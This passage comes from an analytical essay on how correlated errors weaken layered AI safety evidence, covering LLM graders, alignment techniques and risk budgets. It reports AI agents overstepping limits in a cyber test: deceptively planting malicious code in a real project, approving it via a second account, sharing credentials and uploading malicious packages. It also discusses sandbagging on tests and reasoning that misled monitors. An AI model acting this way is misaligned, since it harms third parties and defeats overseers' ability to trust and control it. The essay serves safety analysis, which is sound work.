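But Bloomfield and Littlewood find independence implausible. An engineer who discovers that the tests did not represent real use may realise that the team understands the system poorly, and should then also trust the proof's assumptions less. Involving many different people may not solve this. Physicists around the world measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and still overestimated the accuracy of their results.

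### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study a two-legged argument. One leg is a proof that a program matches its specification, and the other is a series of tests with an oracle to judge the results. As in Bloomfield and Rushby's later example, a mistaken specification makes a mistaken oracle more likely.

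Under one set of assumptions, the proof and the tests each leave 12% doubt about the claim, and together they leave 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%. Under another set, the proof leaves 12%, the tests leave 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%, which is only slightly better than the tests alone.

The remaining doubt depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle are wrong in the same cases. In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high. The oracle's overall reliability can be the same in both scenarios.

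Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful proof makes the claim less credible:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

In this example, any program would pass a check against a wrong specification, while only about 1% would pass against a correct one. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. In nearly all of those 3.7% of cases, the oracle is wrong too, so the tests no longer support the claim.

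Littlewood and Wright admit that some of their inputs look unrealistic, and take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. But AI testers could plausibly face something similar. Suppose a model that is strong in every other science scores close to zero on a new virology test. A broken test or deliberate underperformance might explain that score better than a real lack of knowledge. If the same problem could have affected earlier virology tests, the new result should make the developer less confident in those too.

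### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known experiment on independent failures comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority answer. Its expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*.

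Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

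The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The published counts also show how much a second version still helped. On average, one version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 0.4. A second version therefore made failure about 50 times less likely, a large improvement but far less than the nearly 2,000 times implied by multiplying the failure rates.

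The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved versions from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the overlap. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. People who never speak to each other can still find the same part of a problem difficult, so two teams designing dangerous-capability tests might overlook the same route to harm.

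Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Alignment techniques, which try to make a model behave as its developers intend, may overlap in a similar way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

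Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly, RLAIF replaces most of the human ratings with an AI's, and weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Of the other four, debate has two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result.

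The published table and the text disagree in several places:

| Technique | Failure modes in the published table | What the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Capability jumps or extremes, early deception, emergent misalignment, tasks that are hard to judge, dangerous generalization | Nothing |
| RLAIF and weak-to-strong training | The same five, plus collusion between AI systems | Nothing |
| Debate | The same as RLAIF, but without early deception | Nothing |
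| Representation engineering | Early deception, dangerous generalization | One passage leaves out dangerous generalization |
| Scientist AI | High cost | Adds capability jumps or extremes |
| Iterated amplification | High cost, dangerous generalization | Adds early deception and collusion |

Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Dangerous generalization means that a model learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training and applies it in new situations.

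The central finding holds despite the discrepancies. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, and the only difference is that collusion threatens the other two but not RLHF. The discrepancies matter more for the recommendations. Dung and Mai consider iterated amplification promising partly because it has few failure modes, but following their text raises the number from two to four. Their recommendation to combine debate with representation engineering still looks reasonable, because dangerous generalization is the only weakness the table clearly assigns to both.

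Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is theoretical, and a shared mark in the table is not a measured correlation. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities might defeat RLHF long before it defeats debate. The analysis concerns redundant protections against misaligned AI, so it is relevant to whether a second defence against sabotage would help. It does not show whether the bounds for biological misuse and cyber misuse would fail together.

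### AI graders that make the same mistakes

AI models now grade much of the evidence for safety, as Claude models do at Anthropic. Graders from different companies often make the same mistakes, so adding a grader from another company may not provide an independent second opinion.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. When one model graded others, it scored weaker models too highly because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more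 alike as models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Later studies measured how much a panel of graders is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. A judgement counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

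effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same dataset is 5.8. When all the models agreed, they were right only about 91% of the time.

The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones may overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two graders with the same error rate p,

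chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two graders each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both are wrong is 0.64% + 4.12% = 4.8%. Adding the second grader therefore cuts the error rate by about 40%, whereas an independent one would have cut it by 92%.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between whole evidence lines, such as automated tests and expert trials. If it were also 0.56 in the running example, the probability that both lines are wrong would be 1.7% instead of 0.09%, and the expected total would be 0.74% instead of 0.418%. The second line would still reduce the total, but by less than half as much as it would if the lines were independent.

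More varied graders can help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, but the smaller models are less accurate. On a general test, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a set of safety judgements, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the graders share before choosing how to combine their votes.

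A majority vote can also discard useful information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A developer looking for dangerous behaviour could therefore investigate whenever any grader flags a case, and would miss only the cases that every grader misses. This would produce more false alarms for people to check.

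AI models' estimates of the risks may also have correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If a developer asked these three models how likely its elicitation method was to fail, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

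### Attackers who look for a common weakness

Protections that rarely fail together by accident, through a badly written prompt or a bug in the scoring code, may still fail together when an intelligent attacker searches for their weaknesses. A model may deliberately hide an ability from both automated tests and human experts. A person who wants dangerous advice can keep rewording a request until it gets past both the filter and the monitor.

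Feedback can make an attacker much more likely to get past two monitors, even if the monitors fail independently. Suppose each monitor independently misses 5% of attack strategies. An attacker who picks one strategy at random, with no chance to practise, has a 0.25% chance of getting past both. An attacker who can safely try 1,000 strategies, and see which ones work, has a 1 − 0.9975^1000 = 92% chance of finding at least one that gets past both. Anthropic's experiment with rewritten transcripts fits this pattern, since Claude Mythos Preview got shortcuts past the monitor only when it could revise its work and read the monitor's reasoning.

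The objection is strongest for sabotage, where the model being examined may be the attacker. A model with hidden aims has a reason to deceive auditors, graders and monitors at the same time. Dung and Mai think early deception could defeat five of the seven techniques.

Evidence that rests on something an attacker cannot influence keeps its value however clever the attacker is. A model can undermine capability tests only by deliberately underperforming. Even then, supervised fine-tuning on good examples has recovered hidden abilities in several experiments, and it doesn't need the model to cooperate. People who misuse a model can probe its filters, but they cannot restore dangerous material that the developer removed from the training data unless they obtain the weights. They also cannot make a pathogen easier to grow by finding a better jailbreak.

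Suppose that, in the running example, there is a 0.5% chance that the model is hiding its abilities well enough to defeat both lines of evidence for every threat. The rest of each line's 3% doubt comes from ordinary mistakes, which are independent. The probability that both lines fail is then about 0.56%, and the expected total is 0.51%. Adding more lines that the model can also defeat would never bring the total below 0.4% + 19.6% × 0.5% = 0.498%. The second line removes most of the risk from ordinary mistakes, but the developer needs a different kind of evidence to reduce the risk from deception.

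### What diversity costs

Extra evidence takes money and skilled people, and even a single line of argument can be expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a Paris railway system whose 20,000 lines of code required 100 person-years of safety assurance. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that writing N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper and revived interest in the method. But if the same model writes all the versions, or designs all the tests, it may repeat its mistakes in each one.

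A developer with a fixed budget who uses more methods can put less effort into each. Suppose that splitting the testing team doubles each method's chance of failing from 3% to 6%. If the developer uses the weaker methods for different threats, the expected total rises from 0.988% to 1.576%, well over the risk budget. If it uses two of them as alternative evidence lines for every threat, the total falls to 0.47%, assuming their failures are independent. Two weaker lines are better than one stronger line as long as they fail together less than 3% of the time, which means that when one fails, the other also fails less than half the time.

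Choosing methods with different weaknesses can also make each one harder to carry out. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that a developer who avoids the assumptions of one leg will have to rely on weaker assumptions in the other, and so need more evidence to reach the same confidence. Choosing alignment techniques this way may also lead to a less capable product. Scientist AI avoids most of the weaknesses of RLHF, but Dung and Mai expect it to perform substantially worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

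Knight and Leveson thought that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would probably duplicate only the most critical parts. They also advised against relying on chance to produce variety, because hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to avoid them. A safety team could do the same by using a table of shared premises to find the most widely shared one, then looking for evidence that would still hold if that premise were false. For automated AI research, METR cited one such piece of evidence, the lack of public reports of automation, but this is of little use in predicting what a model might do next year.

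## What should change when a shared assumption comes into doubt?

When a problem with one threat casts doubt on an assumption, the estimate should rise for every other threat whose bound rests on that assumption, often by enough to push the total over the risk budget. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for sabotage risk after AI models had attacked real systems during security tests. Some of its other risk ratings also worsened, but for separate reasons. The company's policy has no rule for how doubt about one risk should affect the ratings of others.

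### How one incident spreads doubt

Suppose the developer in the running example has released the model, and an incident of the kind covered by the biology bound occurs. Its probability was 5% if the elicitation method does not work and 0.1% if it does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method does not work is now

(0.03 × 5%) / (0.03 × 5% + 0.97 × 0.1%) = 0.150% / 0.247% = 60.7%.

The risk from each of the other three threats rises to 0.607 × 5% + 0.393 × 0.1% = 3.08%. Their total rises from 0.741% to 9.2%, although there has been no incident in cyber misuse, automated research or sabotage. If each threat depended on its own assumption, the incident would cast doubt only on the biology bound, and the total for the other three would stay at 0.741%.

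When the threats share only part of their doubt, the effect falls in between. In the earlier case where a common flaw accounts for one point of each 3% doubt, the incident raises the other three threats to about 3.5%.

A developer would hope to learn from something milder than a catastrophe. Milder news also matters, because a small doubt grows roughly in proportion to how much likelier the news is if the assumption is false:

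| News | Chance that the method does not work | Expected total for the next deployment window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.988% |
| A whole window with no catastrophe | 2.5% | 0.88% |
| A warning sign three times as likely if the method does not work | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| A catastrophe from one threat | 60.7% | 12.3% |

A quiet period is weak reassurance, because most deployments would pass without a catastrophe even if the method had failed. The warning sign doubles the total. This developer is so close to its 1% limit that any evidence more than about 2% more likely if the method has failed than if it works would push the total over the limit.

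### The test in July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI agents make 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately allowed. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's post about Anthropic's report.

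In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent looked for an open-source project to attack and picked the wrong one. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and submitted a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then used a second account to approve the change. The project's maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected the change. AISI knows of no real-world harm, but it told the press that it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

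The agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. It still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its account credentials for other agents on the same test to use, and later left instructions for coordinating. That behaviour matters because Anthropic argues that a model which attacked once would probably attack again and give monitors another chance, and this argument depends on different copies making their decisions independently.

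AISI could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and described its evidence as mixed, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. An agent that knew its actions were real would be much more worrying than one that thought the developers were part of an exercise.

### Which premises did the incidents weaken?

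AISI had asked the agents to hack something, so their willingness to attack is only modest evidence that Mythos 5 has harmful goals of its own. It is much stronger evidence against the premise that testing before release would reveal behaviour this serious.

Anthropic (2026) concedes that point in its assessment of four similar incidents, writing that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The incidents occurred in another partner's tests, where a misconfiguration had left models connected to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

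The same assessment weakens the premise that written reasoning is informative. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated, but it later withdrew that interpretation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the setting look more real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

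Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

The incidents left another premise largely unaffected. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence from overseers in any of its four incidents, so we learn little from them about whether the models could sabotage work in secret. A developer has to identify which premise an incident contradicts, then find the arguments that use it. If it asked only whether it was now more worried about the model, it would miss these differences.

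### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The report covers the period to 15 July, before AISI's test, but the company took later events into account. Anthropic attributed the higher sabotage rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That wording could refer to AISI's test, the three incidents Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July, or both. According to ai.rud.is, AISI's test was the main cause, although Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts.

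| Threat | February rating | August rating | Reported reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model | Very low | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | The clearest tests no longer register gains in ability |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, since corrected to low | Low | Biology filters had been off for some contractors |
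| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |

The second row is somewhat uncertain because ai.rud.is describes the rating for automated research as unchanged at low, but Anthropic had rated it very low in February. METR, which reviewed that chapter, expected Anthropic to revise the published version, and such a revision may explain the difference.

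The biology correction came from a deployment error. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate testing or Anthropic's own teams, and found no clearly concerning misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

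So the ratings worsened in the same half-year without a single common cause, but the reasons are still relevant to each other. If a safeguard can be off for eleven months without anyone noticing, Anthropic has less reason to assume that its monitoring for sabotage is running as designed. And if auditing missed the recklessness of Mythos 5, it might also miss deliberate underperformance on biology tests, which Anthropic had considered unlikely mostly because of its alignment work. This second effect is probably small, since recklessness on a hacking task is quite different from hiding knowledge of viruses. But a four-word scale is too coarse to show a small effect anyway, and the rating for novel weapons could stay the same despite a good deal of bad news.

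The August report does recognise that claims in its sabotage argument depend on one another. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the August report says that many of these claims would fail if the first were false. That first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities.

### Can a rating rise while the arguments stay the same?

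Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it raised the rating because of increased uncertainty. This can look like indecision. Weeks earlier, in a 25 June correction to the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) had changed a summary's alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. An instance of Claude that reviewed the August draft wrote that senior people had disagreed about raising the rating.

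The position is coherent if the old rating describes the risk on the assumption that the arguments are sound. In the running example, each conditional bound stays at 0.1% after the incident, but the expected risk from each of the other threats rises about twelvefold, from 0.247% to 3.08%, because the developer trusts the bounds less. The overall rating should reflect that the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to trust its whole method of assessment less, even though they didn't improve its estimate of the harm that a misaligned model would do.

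thezvi makes a different objection: "very low" was never available. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He would call the overall risk at least low and perhaps medium, and notes that none of these words has a strict definition. Without one, nobody can check whether the August increase was the right size, or enter it in a risk budget.

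### Reopening every argument that uses the premise

The developer should start with the arguments for which the doubtful premise is central, using a table of shared premises to find them. It should also review earlier decisions that may have relied on the same premise.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how large such a check can become. AI agents had found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, Anthropic discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case as severe.

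The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. The evidence therefore existed when Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage very low, but nobody had looked at it. Anthropic does not consider this incident worse than the other three.

A review can rely on the same assumption it is meant to test. Claude screened the 9.2 million transcripts, so the result depends on Claude models judging one another fairly. Claude's reasoning had already misled one kind of monitor. An outside investigation helps with this problem, and Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

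Reopening every argument after every incident would be wasteful. If the doubtful premise is central to one argument and marginal to three others, the developer can redo the first and recalculate the risk totals for the other three as if the premise were false. If those totals stay within the risk budget, the developer can revisit the three arguments later.

### Choosing observations that trigger a review

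Anthropic's February report listed discoveries that would cast doubt on each of its thirteen claims about sabotage. The same can be done for a shared assumption, using Bayes' rule to choose which observations to list.

Suppose outside testers keep looking for better ways to elicit the model's abilities after release. If the original method does not work, they have a 30% chance of finding a large gain within a few weeks. If it works, they have a 2% chance of getting a misleading result that looks like a large gain. If the trigger fires, the probability that the method does not work rises from 3% to 32%, and the expected total rises to 6.6%. If it does not fire, the probability falls to 2.2% and the expected total to 0.82%. Averaging the two totals by how likely each is gives 0.988% again, because a developer can't expect in advance that new evidence will raise the total on average.

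The trigger reduces risk only if the developer acts on it. If it would withdraw the model whenever the trigger fired, and always did so before any harm occurred, the expected total would be

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.4% + 0.03 × 0.70 × 20% = 0.80%.

The price is that about two out of three alarms would be false.

A trigger is much less useful if it can fail together with the safeguard it monitors. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biology classifiers for contractors also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing signaled the failure. In another case in the August report, an employee's agents ran without monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out when one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, according to ai.rud.is. The monitors that accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulated internet have the same weakness, because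 they would have raised no alert when the written reasoning was misleading.

Developers also have to avoid moving a trigger once they have set it. In May, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can replace scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, its models may already give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change. thezvi expects companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that the point of agreeing on a response in advance is to accept some sacrifice even then.

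### Holding a margin in reserve

A developer can hold back part of the risk budget to cover doubts that grow after release. The running example has almost no reserve, since its risk total of 0.988% leaves only 0.012 percentage points of the 1% budget.

A shared assumption requires a larger reserve. An extra percentage point of doubt about the common elicitation method adds 0.196 points to the total, compared with 0.049 for a method used for only one threat. If each threat had its own method, the developer could hold one reserve for all four and reasonably hope not to draw on it for all of them at once. Doubt about a shared method raises the risk estimates for all four threats together, so the reserve has to be four times as large to absorb the same rise in doubt.

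To keep 0.2 points in reserve, the developer would have to bring the total down to 0.8%, which it could do by reducing its doubt about the method from 3% to 2%. The reserve would then cover a rise of about one percentage point in that doubt. This is enough for gradual changes, such as better prompting techniques, but no sensible reserve could cover a jump to 60.7%. For large jumps, the developer needs a trigger and a plan for what to do when it fires.

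A developer that has already given the 3% doubt its own budget line needs no further margin for it, unless it suspects that 3% is too low. If it reports only the 0.4% risk that applies when the method works, the margin has to cover all of the doubt. That would take 0.588 percentage points, nearly one and a half times the reported figure, so a customary margin of 10% or 20% would be far too small.

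### Delaying or restricting a release

Once the expected total is over budget and nobody can lower it quickly, a developer can either wait or release less. Anthropic released less when it limited Mythos 5 to invited users and gave the public Claude Fable 5, a version with the same weights and broader blocking classifiers. This kind of restricted release helps against misuse even if tests have underestimated the model, as long as the classifiers do not depend on the assumption in doubt. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

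Holding a model back from customers does much less to reduce the risk of sabotage. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but staff use it heavily for coding and for generating data. Most of the sabotage pathways involve that kind of work, so a delay meant to reduce that risk would have to cover internal use as well. Anthropic took a step toward this by first deploying Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls.

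### What current rules ask

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards, and the code gives under-elicitation as an example. Signatories must judge each risk and the overall risk. But the code doesn't set a size for the margin, and its description of the margin doesn't mention that one error, such as under-elicitation, could affect several risks together. A company could therefore add a modest margin to each risk estimate and still be unprepared for all the estimates to be wrong at once.

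Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess every threat, give an overall assessment and explain why the benefits justify the risks. The policy does not specify how to derive the overall assessment from the separate ones, and it has no rule about errors shared between them.

It comes closest in its section on automated research, where it warns that automating AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. This is a case of one threat triggering others. It also recommends that, once AI does much of the work of risk assessment, developers examine whether AI systems could have manipulated much of the key evidence. In effect, this tests a shared assumption that the evidence has not been manipulated, though the section does not use that term. The recommendation applies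 only at a capability level that Anthropic says its models have not reached.

The policy requires an extra analysis between Risk Reports only when a new model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than earlier ones. If a premise behind an existing model's rating comes into doubt, the analysis could wait up to six months for the next report. Anthropic published its account of the four incidents although this rule did not require it to. Its commitments to delay development cover only highly capable models, and only when the company has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

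According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, California's frontier AI law requires large developers to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Incident reports could help other developers notice that they rely on the same assumption. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for disclosing the biology gap.

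### When a margin is too large

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in its method for testing models. The company dropped the buffer a year later, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. That is a fair objection to the number six, but it applies equally to having no buffer, because zero is also a precise figure. The developer still has to choose a size even if nobody knows the right one.

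Too large a margin also causes problems, though. Suppose a regulator halves the developer's limit to 0.5% to be safe. The four conditional bounds already use 0.4 points, so the chance that the elicitation method fails would have to be below about 0.5%, a sixth of the current estimate. Few developers could honestly claim that about so new a method. The rule would block a deployment that has a 97% chance of carrying a true total of 0.4%, within even the stricter limit. It would also tempt the developer to report 0.5% instead of 3%. That would be worse than a thin margin, because nobody could see that the doubt had been understated.

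Anthropic also argues that if a careful company pauses while others go on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. The blog ai.rud.is makes a related complaint that Mythos 5 remains restricted while, in the blogger's opinion, equally capable models are freely available. This argument has some force for misuse, because an attacker can switch to another model, but less for sabotage inside a company, which depends on that company's own models and safeguards. thezvi adds that a developer cannot be objective about whether its own continued work passes a cost-benefit test.

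A short delay to settle the shared question can be much less of a burden than a permanent margin. If a few weeks of stronger elicitation could show for certain whether the method works, the developer would have a 97% chance of releasing with an expected total risk of 0.4%, and a 3% chance of learning that it should not release at all. The developer would lose those weeks in every case, but a stricter limit could prevent the deployment altogether. Where no study could settle the question, as may be true of a model's hidden motives, the developer has to rely on a reserve and on safeguards that do not depend on the shared assumption.
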